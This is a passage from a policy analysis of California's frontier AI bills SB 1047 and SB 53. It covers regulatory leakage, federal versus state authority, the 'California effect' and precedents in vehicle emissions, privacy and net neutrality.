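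Modified versions, which Lofgren and Eshoo singled out, are harder to control. The bill's threshold for fine-tuned models was $10 million, so someone in Ohio who spent $50,000 retraining an open model would have had no duties under it. The bill instead relied on the original developer to stop a dangerous model before anyone could copy it, and required that developer's tests to allow for such changes. If the developer misjudged the risk, neither the bill nor any other domestic law could have retrieved the copies.

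As Wiener described the bill, it would not have covered a developer that did no business in California. Few American companies able to spend $100 million on a training run were likely to have no business there. Limiting the bill to models with a link to California would have made it safer in court but narrowed its reach, because a Texas company could then have argued that publishing weights on a server in Texas created no such link. A federal statute would not face this tradeoff, at least within the United States.

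Congress, like California, could not easily have made Chinese developers run safety tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned from experts after his veto, named eight noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. Three came from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had published the weights of theirs. DeepSeek said the final training run for the model underlying R1, its entry on the list, cost under $6 million in computing, so even a worldwide version of SB 1047 with the same thresholds would have missed it.

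Leakage reduces a rule's value but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. In the worked example, a rule that costs $50 million and prevents $100 million of harm is worthwhile for the country as long as less than half its effect leaks away. Lofgren and Eshoo's phrase implies that nearly all of the effect would leak away, but they gave no estimate. In 2024 the claim was weak for large American developers, almost all of which did business in California, and stronger for modified and foreign models. It also concerned only weapons that need physical materials. SB 1047 covered cyberattacks on power grids too, and controls on laboratory equipment do nothing to prevent those.

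In the 1990s, some writers made a similar argument that no territorial government could regulate the internet, because content would arrive from elsewhere. Goldsmith and Sykes (2001), in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, replied that governments were already regulating users, internet providers and banks within their borders, which made unwanted content more expensive and harder to get even when it came from abroad. That reply works well for gambling or pornography, where a state achieves something by reducing the total. It is weaker when one determined group with one copy could do the damage. Still, running a very large model takes expensive hardware, which many users rent, so a state could regulate some of the companies that rent it out.

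### Federal law and a state acting alone

The theory favours a federal rule for dangers that spread across the whole country. Members of Congress represent Americans in every state, both those who would pay for the rule and those it would protect. A uniform rule also loses little, because each developer makes one model for the whole country. Oates added that research into hazards and how to control them is a national task, since every state can use the results. He said the same of setting standards for products that would be very expensive to make in a separate version for each state.

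Congress can also make the wrong choice. Suppose a majority from the other 49 states ignored Californians entirely. That majority's states would bear the rest of the cost and receive the rest of the protection, so with c at 0.5 it would pass a rule that prevented harm worth only 0.56 times its cost. That would be too much regulation, but the error is much smaller than California's in the same row of the table, because the majority would be ignoring 11.5 percent of the population instead of 88.5 percent. Congress would also tend to ignore foreigners, who make up about 96 percent of the world's people and would share the harm from a pandemic. Oates held that truly global pollution needs a global solution, and Lofgren and Eshoo's point about international negotiation applies the same reasoning to AI.

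States can reduce spillovers by cooperating, but Oates found a mixed record. A commission for the Delaware River never overcame the separate interests of its four states, while a later agreement on the Chesapeake Bay did better. He thought cooperation was hardest when the harm runs one way, as when an upstream state pollutes a downstream one, because the upstream state gains nothing by stopping. California is the upstream state in frontier AI, but other states depend less on its goodwill than the pollution cases would suggest. New York can impose duties on a Californian developer that sells its models to New Yorkers, whereas a downstream state cannot regulate a factory across the border.

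State laws may also show the country what works. Oates doubted that Congress would have created a national market in sulphur emission permits in 1990 if states had not tried such markets first. Frontier AI rules are only partly suited to such experiments. Researchers can compare Illinois's audits and New York's reporting deadline with California's practice, but they cannot compare accident rates under different state duties on training, because people in every state use the same models.

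Oates concluded his review of the theory by saying that the choice is between flawed local decisions and flawed national ones, and that only evidence can show which is better in a given case. For SB 1047, the evidence is too thin to show whether California was likely to regulate too much or too little. The state's financial interests suggest it would regulate slightly too little, but it would regulate too much if its legislators cared about protecting other states and ignored the costs to them. Either bias is a good reason to prefer a well-made federal law, but neither proves that the bill was a mistake. If the bill would have prevented more harm than it cost the whole country, the country would have gained from it, however the benefits and costs were divided between California and other states.

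## California's concentration of AI developers as a reason to regulate there

Most of the companies that SB 1047 would have regulated are headquartered in or near San Francisco. Many Californian politicians thought this gave their state a better claim than others to write the rules. Newsom made the point even in his veto message, citing the state's 32 leading AI companies just before he mentioned his responsibility to regulate them.

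The concentration of AI developers in California could be a reason to regulate them there in four ways. It might give the state legal power over the companies, access to people who understand the technology, responsibility for harm that local companies do elsewhere, or a strong interest in getting the rules right. Each of these requires different evidence and a different number of companies to support it.

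### What the figure counts

Newsom gave no source for the 32 in his veto message, and officials have changed both the number and the description. In September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener's office put it at 35 of the top 50. Officials repeated that number at a state AI summit in May 2024, according to HeySoCal's *Gov. Newsom hosts AI summit in San Francisco*. The governor's office used 32 again in March 2025 in *California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies*, also without a source. By June it was giving 33.

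That September the office described the 33 companies as "privately held" in *California is now home to 3 of the 4 highest valuation companies* (2025). The count therefore left out Google's parent, Alphabet, which is publicly traded, though the release celebrated its reaching a value of $3 trillion. In January 2026 Newsom said the 32 were among the top 50 by market capitalization, according to Deep News' *Dialogue with California Governor Newsom* (2026). He was probably using the term loosely, since it usually means the total value of a company's publicly traded shares, which private companies don't have.

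The most likely source of the figure of 35 companies is the AI 50, a yearly Forbes list of private AI companies. Axios' *California goes all in on AI* (2023) reported that over 80 percent of the American companies on the list were Californian. Thirty-five Californian companies would be over 80 percent if the list had no more than 43 American companies.

Such a list measures the start-up industry better than it measures frontier AI. The eight noteworthy frontier models that Bommasani and colleagues named in March 2025 are a better guide. Five came from American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), all headquartered in California. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and China's DeepSeek were private, so a list of private companies would have missed half of the eight developers. Bommasani and colleagues offered the models as examples rather than a full count, and Amazon and Microsoft,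 which are based in Washington State, also train large models. Still, California's share of American frontier developers is probably higher than 32 in 50 suggests.

### Legal power over the companies

California did not need AI developers to be based there to regulate them. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener tied the bill's duties to doing business in the state, and the text that the Legislature passed did not mention headquarters. The law firm Morgan Lewis read the bill similarly, saying in a note reproduced by Longterm Wiki that it would cover any developer that offered services in California, wherever it had its headquarters.

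A law that applied only to developers headquartered in California would have been much weaker. It would have exempted Amazon and Microsoft no matter how many Californians used their models, and a California developer could have escaped it by moving its head office to Nevada while still selling to Californians. It would also have put Californian companies at a disadvantage against rivals elsewhere, which Wiener said his approach avoided.

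A developer's location does help a state sue it, though. A company can face any lawsuit in the state where it is incorporated or has its main offices, but elsewhere the claim generally has to relate to what it did in that state. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court would not let a court in California hear claims against Daimler about events in Argentina, although its subsidiary sold many cars in California. If a San Francisco developer trained a dangerous model in Texas and used it only internally, California could at least bring the developer to court. To sue a Texas developer in California, the state would first have to show that the case related to California.

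The reach of the whistleblower rules also depended on where people worked. SB 1047 would have let employees report concerns to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner, and it used the California Labor Code's definition of an employee. State employment laws mostly protect people who work in the state, so these rules could have protected a large part of the frontier workforce in California but almost nobody in a state without developers.

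### Access to talent

According to the Governor's Office, California had nearly 1.5 million tech workers in 2024, and its universities awarded 25,600 technology degrees that year. But a regulator needs people who do not work for the companies it regulates, and in the Bay Area those companies are the obvious employers for anyone who can evaluate a frontier model. SB 1047 would have barred members of the Board of Frontier Models from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated, excluding developers' current staff and any former staff who had kept their shares. The board's AI industry seat would have had to go to someone from a company outside the bill's scope.

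Universities are a better source of independent advice. Newsom asked for the report by Bommasani and colleagues in September 2024, and a draft appeared the following March. Twelve of the thirteen people in its writing and editing group worked at Stanford or Berkeley, which is good evidence that California can call on local experts quickly. But the draft's reviewers included scholars from Harvard, Princeton and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, so a state without a university like Stanford could also have found help. Reviewing a policy paper is also much less work than testing models every few months.

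OpenAI thought that using this talent would do harm. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that states competing with the federal government for scarce experts would "dilute the already limited expertise across agencies". The concern is reasonable if many states set up testing agencies, but it was a weak objection to the final bill. The legislature had removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, and a part-time board of nine would have taken few experts from the federal government.

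Kevin Kiley, a Republican congressman from California, did not think being home to the industry qualified the state to regulate it. At a House hearing in September 2025 he praised its "breathtaking innovation", but called it a "fairly fantastical notion" that the state was the right body to regulate a technology whose creators do not fully understand it (The Hill's *'We have no peers'*). That objection would also rule out regulation by Congress.

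### Responsibility for what local companies do

Newsom has relied on this claim more than the others. In March 2025 his office quoted him as saying that a state with over half of the world's top AI companies has "a unique responsibility". Bommasani and colleagues wrote that California has "both the capability and responsibility" to help keep the technology safe. The reasoning is that a state that profits from an industry and can restrain it owes some care to the people the industry may hurt elsewhere.

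American law can protect a state from harm that originates in another state. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the Supreme Court sided with Georgia against two companies whose Tennessee smelters sent fumes across the border and damaged forests and crops. The Court did not hold that Tennessee had a duty to regulate the smelters. California's responsibility for its developers is therefore moral and political, and a governor could try to meet it by lobbying for a federal law as well as by signing a state one.

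A state's responsibility for its frontier developers does not depend on how many it has. If Wyoming had one, it would be as responsible for that company as California is for Google. California's large share of the industry matters in practice because, if California does nothing, almost no other state can regulate an American frontier developer as its home government. Other states can still regulate the models sold to their residents, so calling California's responsibility "unique" overstates it.

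### A stake in the industry

The California Legislature began SB 1047's findings by stating that California leads the world in AI, and said the state had an essential role in gaining the technology's benefits while avoiding its worst risks. Both an AI disaster and the decline of the industry would hurt California, so its government has reason to take both seriously.

Opponents saw the same concentration as a reason not to regulate in California. NVCA (2024), the trade association for venture capital investors, pointed to more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups that had raised money since 2020 and warned of harm to the state's economy. Hardly any of them would have trained a model costing over $100 million, so the number is weak evidence of whom the bill would have regulated. Lofgren's point about open models was stronger, because start-ups do build on them. Khanna, who represents part of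 Silicon Valley, feared that the bill would "hurt California's spirit of innovation", in a statement reprinted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*.

Concentration also affects whom legislators hear from. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, among the opponents of the June draft. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, who were among the House members who asked for a veto, had districts in San Jose, Palo Alto and Santa Clara, according to Government Technology's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Not every local politician opposed the bill, however, as Wiener, who represents San Francisco, supported it.

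The danger is regulatory capture, in which a government comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. California's record is mixed. Developers won large changes to SB 1047 in August and then got the veto they wanted, but both houses had passed the bill by wide margins. A year later Newsom said of SB 53 that "we worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry" (The Hill). The title of his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), shows how closely he ties regulation to promoting the industry. Khanna called SB 53 a "strong start" because its revisions avoided excessive liability, which suggests his worry about innovation had been about how SB 1047 was written.

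### Would Texas or Wyoming have an equal claim?

Texas and Wyoming have the same police power as California. If either had passed a law identical to SB 1047, it could, on Wiener's reading, have bound any developer that did business there. The practical difference would have been the size of the state's market. The table is based on a hypothetical developer with $1 billion of American revenue, spread evenly by population, and a hypothetical rule that prevents $100 million of expected harm a year across the country.

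| State | Share of US population | Revenue lost by leaving | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 11.5% | $115 million | $11.5 million |
| Texas | 9.2% | $92 million | $9.2 million |
| Wyoming | 0.17% | $1.7 million | $170,000 |

If compliance cost $10 million a year, the developer would obey California or Texas and stop selling in Wyoming. Wyoming's law would also be harder to defend in court, since a judge applying Pike balancing would weigh nearly the same burden against a much smaller local benefit. Wyoming would have the same legal right as California to pass the law, but much less reason to do so.

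Texas has nearly as strong a claim to regulate as California, although none of the five headquarters are there. Its claim might even be stronger for the bill's rules on operators of computing clusters, because it has many large data centres. California has the advantage in matters that depend on offices and staff, such as whistleblower protection, a company's internal use of its own models and the decisions executives make before a release. The concentration of developers is therefore a good reason for California to regulate what happens inside the companies, but a weaker reason for it to control which models they may sell, since any state with enough customers could do that.

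New York and Illinois, which have large markets but few frontier developers, have acted on roughly this basis. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, a September 2026 release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, ranks their laws and California's as the three strongest in the country. It reports that legislators from all three states jointly asked AI companies to agree on slowing frontier development, with independent checks, until safety research catches up.

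### The warning that companies would leave

Lofgren's letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models. OpenAI quoted this warning in its own letter and added that California's "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" would leave too. The only example in either letter was Meta's withholding of models from Europe.

Incorporating elsewhere would have achieved almost nothing. Many Californian companies, including Alphabet, are already incorporated in Delaware. Moving the head office would have been expensive and, if courts accepted Wiener's reading, would have left the company with the same duties. It would also have separated the company from the researchers and investors who drew the industry to California. Engineers had little reason to leave unless their employers did, and most entrepreneurs' companies would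 have been far below the bill's thresholds.

A more serious possibility is that developers would withhold models from California, as Meta did with a Llama model in Europe. But Llama models were free to download, so Meta lost little direct revenue, whereas OpenAI would have had to stop selling to Californians.

Wiener replied that similar predictions about earlier Californian laws, including the state's privacy law, had "consistently proven false". The privacy law is a fair comparison, since it also applies to companies that do business in California, wherever they have their offices. California is still the centre of the industry, but that does not show how many companies would have started or expanded there without the law. The warning is more plausible as a prediction of gradual loss, with founders opening their next office in another state because they expect more rules, including some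 that depend on location.

There is little evidence yet on whether SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has driven AI developers out of California. At Davos that month, Newsom boasted that "others aren't even close" (Deep News), but he was answering a question about wealthy people moving to Texas. xAI's complaint against Colorado is better evidence, because in April it still listed the main developers' headquarters in California. However, three months is a short time for a company to move, and a list of headquarters would not show whether a developer had withheld a model or built a new laboratory elsewhere. Even if a developer did leave, SB 53 might not be the reason, since companies also move for lower taxes, cheaper housing or more electricity.

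Even if no AI developers left California for several years, that would only partly answer Lofgren and OpenAI, because they were predicting the effects of a duty of reasonable care and a ban on releasing dangerous models, and SB 53 contains neither. OpenAI's complaint about SB 53 was also milder. The company warned Newsom that the law could become a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act, which critics blame for slowing construction in the state (The Hill).

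## California's record of setting standards for the whole country

*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* quotes Wiener calling the veto a missed chance for California to lead on technology, "just as we did around data privacy and net neutrality". The best-known example of California's influence is its limits on car exhaust. In all three cases, a Californian rule changed what companies did in other states. But the car example is the least useful for frontier AI, because Congress gave California special permission only for cars.

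### How a state rule spreads

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, coined the term "California effect" for the tendency of the state's strict rules to spread. In the radio report *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (Ma and Woods, 2022), he explains that a company that doesn't want to make one product for California and another for everywhere else can make them all to the Californian standard. The market is large enough to make this worthwhile, since Californians spent about one of every eight consumer dollars in the United States in 2020.

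Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, applied the idea to the European Union and distinguished two ways a rule can spread. In the de facto version, companies follow the strict rule everywhere even though no other government has changed its law. In the de jure version, other governments adopt the rule, often because companies that already comply want their competitors to bear the same costs. In Vogel's example, German carmakers in the 1970s sold many cars in California and had to meet its limits anyway, so they pressed the European Commission to set similar ones.

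Bradford argues that a government can impose its rules on a wider market only if five conditions hold. The government needs a large market, the capacity to regulate (expertise and the power to punish companies or shut them out), and a political preference for strict rules. It must regulate something that cannot move away, such as sales to its own consumers. Companies must also find it impossible or too expensive to follow different rules in different places, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

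Non-divisibility can have several causes. Dow Chemical decided that its entire output would comply with the EU's chemical rules because separate production would have cost too much. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the merger could not go ahead anywhere, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in only one market. By contrast, film distributors gave DVDs regional codes to sell different versions at different prices, and employers follow different labour laws in different countries.

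The evidence for a general California effect is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found evidence consistent with it in developing countries that exported cars to places with stricter emission limits. But *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) looked at American states' total spending on pollution control from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". The state's influence over car design evidently did not extend to environmental policy as a whole, so its past success does not show that its AI rules would spread.

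### Bradford's conditions and a frontier model

California meets the condition on market size because a large developer would lose far more revenue by no longer selling in the state than it would spend on complying. It meets the condition on immobile targets when it regulates sales, because customers stay in California even if a developer moves its head office to Texas. Training runs and rented computers are easier to move, so SB 1047's rules on computing clusters would have been less likely to spread.

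California's capacity to regulate frontier AI is more doubtful. SB 1047's penalties were large, but the legislature had removed from the bill the division that would have supplied technical advice. SB 53 relies less on the state's technical expertise because it mostly requires disclosure, but its penalties are also much smaller.

Under Bradford's theory the strictest government's rules prevail, and California no longer has the strictest rules on incident reports and audits. Bradford foresaw that when each government is strictest on a different point, a company that cannot separate its markets ends up following a combination of rules stricter than any one government wanted. A developer that uses a single compliance programme from 2028 would be in roughly that position.

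Non-divisibility depends on which activity a law regulates. Because a developer trains one set of weights for everyone, a rule about training affects every user in the country. Most testing is indivisible too, since the results describe the same weights wherever people use them. Release can vary by state, because a company can block Californian users, delay a launch there or have a chatbot behave differently for them. Meta, for example, has withheld models from Europe. A company loses that choice if it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy them into California.

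SB 1047 would have regulated both training and release. Its duties before training would in practice have strongly affected any developer that stayed in the Californian market. Its ban on release had no clause on territory, and would have reached other states to the extent that developers preferred to launch everywhere at once or the ban applied to launches elsewhere. Disclosure rules spread more easily than either, because once a developer publishes a safety framework to satisfy California, readers in other states can use it without any further decision by the company.

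### Vehicle emissions

California began regulating vehicle emissions in 1957, almost a decade before the federal government, according to the National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*. In 1965 a federal health official warned Congress that carmakers would go out of their minds if Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania each set a different standard. Two years later, with several states preparing to copy California, the industry asked for a single national rule. Congress agreed and barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles.

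California's members of Congress won an exception in the 1967 act, which required the federal government to waive the ban for any state that had adopted such standards before 30 March 1966. Only California qualified. Congress cited the state's severe smog and its early work on the problem, and thought carmakers could cope with "only one potential variation". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must now grant a waiver unless it finds that California acted arbitrarily, does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or has set standards inconsistent with the federal act.

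Carmakers wanted a single standard and feared having to meet 51, but Congress allowed two, California's and the federal one. In 1977 it let other states adopt California's standards, provided theirs were identical and gave carmakers two years' notice. In 1990 it also forbade those states to do anything that would require a "third vehicle", meaning one that was neither the Californian nor the federal model.

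The arrangement seems to have worked well for public health. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made* (2026) reports that cars are 99 percent cleaner than in 1970 and that California's early use of its authority was a major reason catalytic converters became standard.

In 2025 Congress passed three resolutions cancelling EPA waivers for California, including the one for the state's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, and President Trump signed them on 12 June. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority overturn a recent agency rule, although the Government Accountability Office had concluded that waivers were not rules.

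California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had misused the act and intruded on state authority. The federal government could point to a clause that bars courts from reviewing actions taken under the act. Unless a court sets the resolutions aside, the cancelled standards have no effect in California or in the states that copied them, because those states may adopt only standards for which California has a waiver. The EPA also may not issue a substantially similar waiver without new legislation. Congress left the waiver section of the Clean Air Act in place, so California can still apply for other waivers.

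This history is a poor guide to frontier AI because California's freedom to regulate cars comes from Congress. The 1967 act took the power to set emissions standards for new cars away from every state except California. In 2024, California didn't need permission from Congress to regulate frontier AI, but it also had no legal advantage over other states.

The reasons Congress gave also apply poorly to frontier AI. Cars sold in Los Angeles add to its smog, so California could reduce a local problem with its own standard. The state has no comparable claim that a pandemic or an attack on the power grid would hurt it more than other places. It is also easier to make different versions of a car for different states than different versions of a model. Bradford uses carmakers as an example of companies that vary their technology to suit different emission standards, and Congress assumed in the 1990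 amendments that manufacturers would go on building a separate car for the other states.

The 1967 debate could help opponents of SB 1047 more than supporters. Congress thought then that a complex product designed years in advance for a national market needed consistent rules, and a frontier model fits that description at least as well as a car does. But Congress was providing for federal emission standards when it displaced the states' standards, and in 2024 it had no federal standards for frontier models to replace state rules.

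### Data privacy

California's privacy law is a closer match to SB 1047 because the state acted under its ordinary powers. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave residents the right to see and delete the personal data companies hold about them and to stop its sale. It was the first comprehensive privacy statute in any state, and it had no federal equivalent.

Companies could vary these rights by state, and many offered them only to Californians, though Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would extend the law's core rights to all its American customers. The main effect was therefore on other legislatures. Holyoak (2024) said in *When Pigs Fly*, a speech she gave as a member of the Federal Trade Commission, that only five states had such laws before the 2022–23 legislative sessions and that 18 had them by June 2024.

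Those states followed California in regulating privacy, but most modeled their laws on Virginia's 2021 act, which is friendlier to business. California still differs from them on points such as consumers' right to sue after a data breach. Holyoak warned that state laws could conflict, for example when one state requires companies to ask before using data and another only lets people object. A company could usually satisfy both by asking first, so these rules differ in strictness but don't usually conflict. She also cited an estimate that 50 different laws could cost more than $1 trillion over a decade, but that assumes nearly three times as many laws as existed when she spoke.

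The first state to act also makes mistakes that it has to correct. Rinehart (2024), in *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California*, an essay against SB 1047, counted at least nine revisions to fix definitions in the 2018 act and the 2020 ballot measure that expanded it. He took this as a reason for caution. It may also be a reason to have one state go first, since a state legislature can amend its own law more easily than Congress can amend a federal one, and other states can copy the corrected version.

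Congress allowed California to set these standards. In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a national privacy bill that would have overridden most state privacy laws. Eshoo and Barragán, both from California, cast the two votes against it, and both signed the letter against SB 1047 two years later. Pelosi, then Speaker, said the bill did not guarantee the protections Californians already had, and the House never voted on it. There is still no comprehensive federal privacy law. California's lead encouraged other states to act, but it also gave the state's powerful congressional delegation a reason to oppose federal laws that would override California's.

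### Net neutrality

Wiener also wrote SB 822, the 2018 net neutrality law that Pelosi had backed. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its own rules, it declared that states could not replace them. Washington State had passed a net neutrality law months before California, but California's was more detailed and covered a much larger market.

The Justice Department sued over this law on the day Governor Jerry Brown signed it, and dropped the case in 2021 after the presidency changed hands. Internet providers continued their own suit, but in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) the Ninth Circuit refused to block the law. The FCC had classified broadband as a service it had little power to regulate, and the court held that an agency without authority to regulate a service could not forbid states to regulate it. The court also rejected the argument that federal communications law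 left no room for state regulation. In January 2025 another appeals court struck down the FCC's attempt to restore national net neutrality rules, which left state laws as the main protection.

SB 822 affected people outside California. It banned some arrangements in which companies paid to exempt their content from customers' data limits. In 2021 AT&T ended such a programme nationwide, explaining that the internet does not recognise state borders. Few other states passed similar laws, so the rule's influence elsewhere came mostly from companies' decisions.

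SB 822, California's net neutrality law, is the closest legal precedent for SB 1047. Congress had not acted, and California wrote a rule for a national industry that the federal government had chosen not to regulate. A federal agency that opposed SB 1047 would have had an even weaker legal basis than the FCC had, because no statute gave any agency authority over frontier AI safety. But the Ninth Circuit's ruling on SB 822 addressed preemption, so it would not have settled a dormant Commerce Clause challenge to SB 1047. SB 822 also governs a service that providers deliver to customers in California, which is easier to confine to the state than a training run.

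| Subject | Position of Congress | Position of the federal executive | How California's rule spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions | Authorised in 1967, fought in 2025 | Usually granted waivers | Federal law let other states copy it exactly |
| Data privacy | Tolerated | Little direct opposition | Other states wrote their own versions |
| Net neutrality | Tolerated | Sued in 2018, withdrew in 2021 | Some companies changed nationwide practice |
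| Frontier AI (SB 53) | Tolerated so far | Opposed from 2025 | Two states adopted closely similar laws |

### The spread of SB 53

Newsom's expert group (Bommasani and colleagues) wrote in June 2025 that California could offer "a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders", and advised states to work towards harmony while trying out new policies. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) reported a few months later that New York had already replicated the law and that Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois were considering similar bills. Illinois had enacted one by the following summer.

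Other states seem to have drawn on both SB 1047, which was vetoed, and SB 53, rather than simply replicating one law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Like SB 1047, the act banned risky releases. New York dropped that ban and moved the act closer to SB 53 only after Hochul objected. Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, which was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53, so it seems to have borrowed from the vetoed bill or at least had the same idea.

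New York followed California on frontier AI faster than any state had on privacy. Virginia passed the second comprehensive privacy law almost three years after California's, whereas Hochul signed the RAISE Act less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53. California's AI law gave other states definitions and thresholds that developers already had to work with. This fits Bradford's account of de jure spread, although nobody has shown that developers asked New York to match California for that reason.

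The three states have about 72 million people, or 21 percent of the population, and all three had Democratic governors when they acted. Privacy laws reached Republican states such as Utah and Texas within five years. Frontier laws may do the same, but the sponsor of Utah's bill withdrew it in 2026. Bommasani and colleagues noted that many developers had published safety frameworks before any state required them, so SB 53 did not originate every practice it requires. It made publication compulsory and added penalties for companies that ignore their own frameworks.

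SB 53's success is therefore good evidence that one state can lead on disclosure, but much weaker evidence that it could lead on limits to what developers may train or release. The only other legislature to pass such a limit dropped it before the governor signed the bill. SB 1047 might not have needed other states to copy it, though. If a developer had trained a model more carefully to satisfy California, people in the other 49 states would have used the same model. Supporters saw this as an advantage of the bill, and critics saw it as the reason a state should not have passed it.

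### Legislating for people who cannot vote in California

Holyoak objected on democratic grounds in her 2024 speech, which was mainly about the pork ruling, calling it "troubling that states are legislating for those to whom they are not accountable". She borrowed a hypothetical example from a brief by Iowa, in which Iowa's legislature protects lobsters by regulating how Atlantic fishermen catch them. The fishermen could not vote against the law, which would not put any Iowans out of work.

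Holyoak added that only large states can do this effectively. Atlantic fishermen could give up Iowa's 3.2 million people, but few industries can stop selling to California's 38.9 million. The complaint is older than the AI debate and arises even where Congress has approved the state's power. Ma and Woods report that in 2022 attorneys general from 17 states told the EPA its exemption for cars gave California too much power.

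SB 1047 would have differed from Iowa's lobster law because most of the companies it regulated were Californian. They could lobby in Sacramento, and their lobbying won large amendments and then a veto. But a hospital in Ohio, for example, that might have received a later or more cautious model had no representative in the California Assembly, and neither did the Ohioans whom the bill might have protected from an attack.

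Holyoak preferred to leave the choice to the market, where shoppers who care about pigs can buy pork with a crate-free label. That would not work for the harms in SB 1047. The victims of a cyberattack on a power grid may not be customers of the company whose model helped the attacker, so they cannot protect themselves by buying a safer model. If no government acts, the executives of a few Californian companies, whom Ohioans do not elect either, decide how much risk people in Ohio bear.

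Americans outside California have a remedy in Congress, which can override a state's rule. Other states hold 383 of the 435 House seats and 98 of the 100 Senate seats. In 2025, a year too late to affect SB 1047, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from regulating AI. Senators from every region were willing to let state laws stand, but the vote covered far more than frontier models, so it was hardly an endorsement of California's approach to them.

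The strength of the objection depends on how much a law decides for people outside the state. SB 53 makes companies publish information that people in every state can read, and leaves the decision to release a model with the developer. SB 1047 would have let a California court judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care with a model that the whole country used. The objection has force against that power, and more than it has against California's car standards, because representatives of all the states had voted to let California set its own.

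## Congressional inaction as a justification for state law

Supporters of SB 1047's most direct answer to the claim that California should have deferred to Congress was that Congress had had years to write its own rule and had not done so. Wiener made this argument to Lofgren on 11 August 2024 and again ten days later, when OpenAI came out against the bill. Americans who dislike a Californian rule can also ask Congress to override it.

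### Wiener's argument

In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener told Lofgren that federal action on technology had been "limited at best" and that California had repeatedly stepped in. He argued that the state had "a duty to use our authority" because AI was advancing quickly and could do serious harm. OpenAI (2024) then wrote to him that the federal government should regulate frontier models. In PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". He agreed that "ideally Congress would handle this", but said that it had not and that he doubted it would.

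The argument has five premises:

1. Frontier models may soon help people carry out mass-casualty attacks or very damaging cyberattacks.
2. A federal law against this danger would be better than a state law.
3. Congress has not passed one and probably will not do so in time.
4. California has the legal power to act.
5. A state law would be better than no law.

If all five are true, California should act. Wiener did not argue for the fifth in this context, though much of the rest of his letter to Lofgren defends the bill's merits. Newsom's veto shows why the fifth matters. He accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did not, but thought this bill was the wrong way to do it.

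For the first premise, Wiener cited a Bloomberg report in which an expert who had tested whether an advanced model could help with biological weapons said such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" within a year. He also cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Lofgren had written that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Esvelt's forecast doesn't refute her, but Wiener needed only to show a serious chance that models would become dangerous before Congress acted. The first and third premises therefore have to be judged together, since a danger twenty years away would leave Congress plenty of time.

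The fourth premise limits the argument. Congressional inaction gives a state a reason to use a power it already has, but does not give it a new one. For example, the Senate's failure to ratify a treaty with Mexico does not allow California to sign one, however urgent the subject.

Inaction also gave every state the same reason to act, because Congress had done no more to protect people in Wyoming than people in California. A legislator who relies on this argument should therefore expect other states to use it too, and has good reason to write a law that they can copy.

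### What Congress had passed

Wiener claimed that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". Floppy disks went out of general use around 2000, and the claim is false if taken literally. Gandhi, writing for Encode Justice to the House Democrats who opposed the bill, likewise called the TikTok ban the only exception to congressional inaction.

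| Federal law | Year | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| FOSTA | 2018 | Removed part of websites' protection under Section 230 where they facilitate sex trafficking |
| National AI Initiative Act | 2020 | Coordinated federal AI research and led to NIST's voluntary framework |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | 2022 | Ordered rules requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours |
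| CHIPS and Science Act | 2022 | Provided about $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research |
| TikTok law | 2024 | Required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to American app stores |
| Take It Down Act | 2025 | Made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them |

Lofgren had mentioned the 2020 act in the letter Wiener was answering, and he did not respond to the point.

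His claim holds up better if it is limited to laws that put general duties on a large part of the technology industry. He said Congress had not legislated on data privacy, the harms of social media or net neutrality, and a law on any of these would have imposed such duties. The laws in the table mostly spend money, deal with one kind of crime or single out a foreign-owned company. SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of care on every developer of the largest models, which is closer to the kind of law that Congress had failed to pass.

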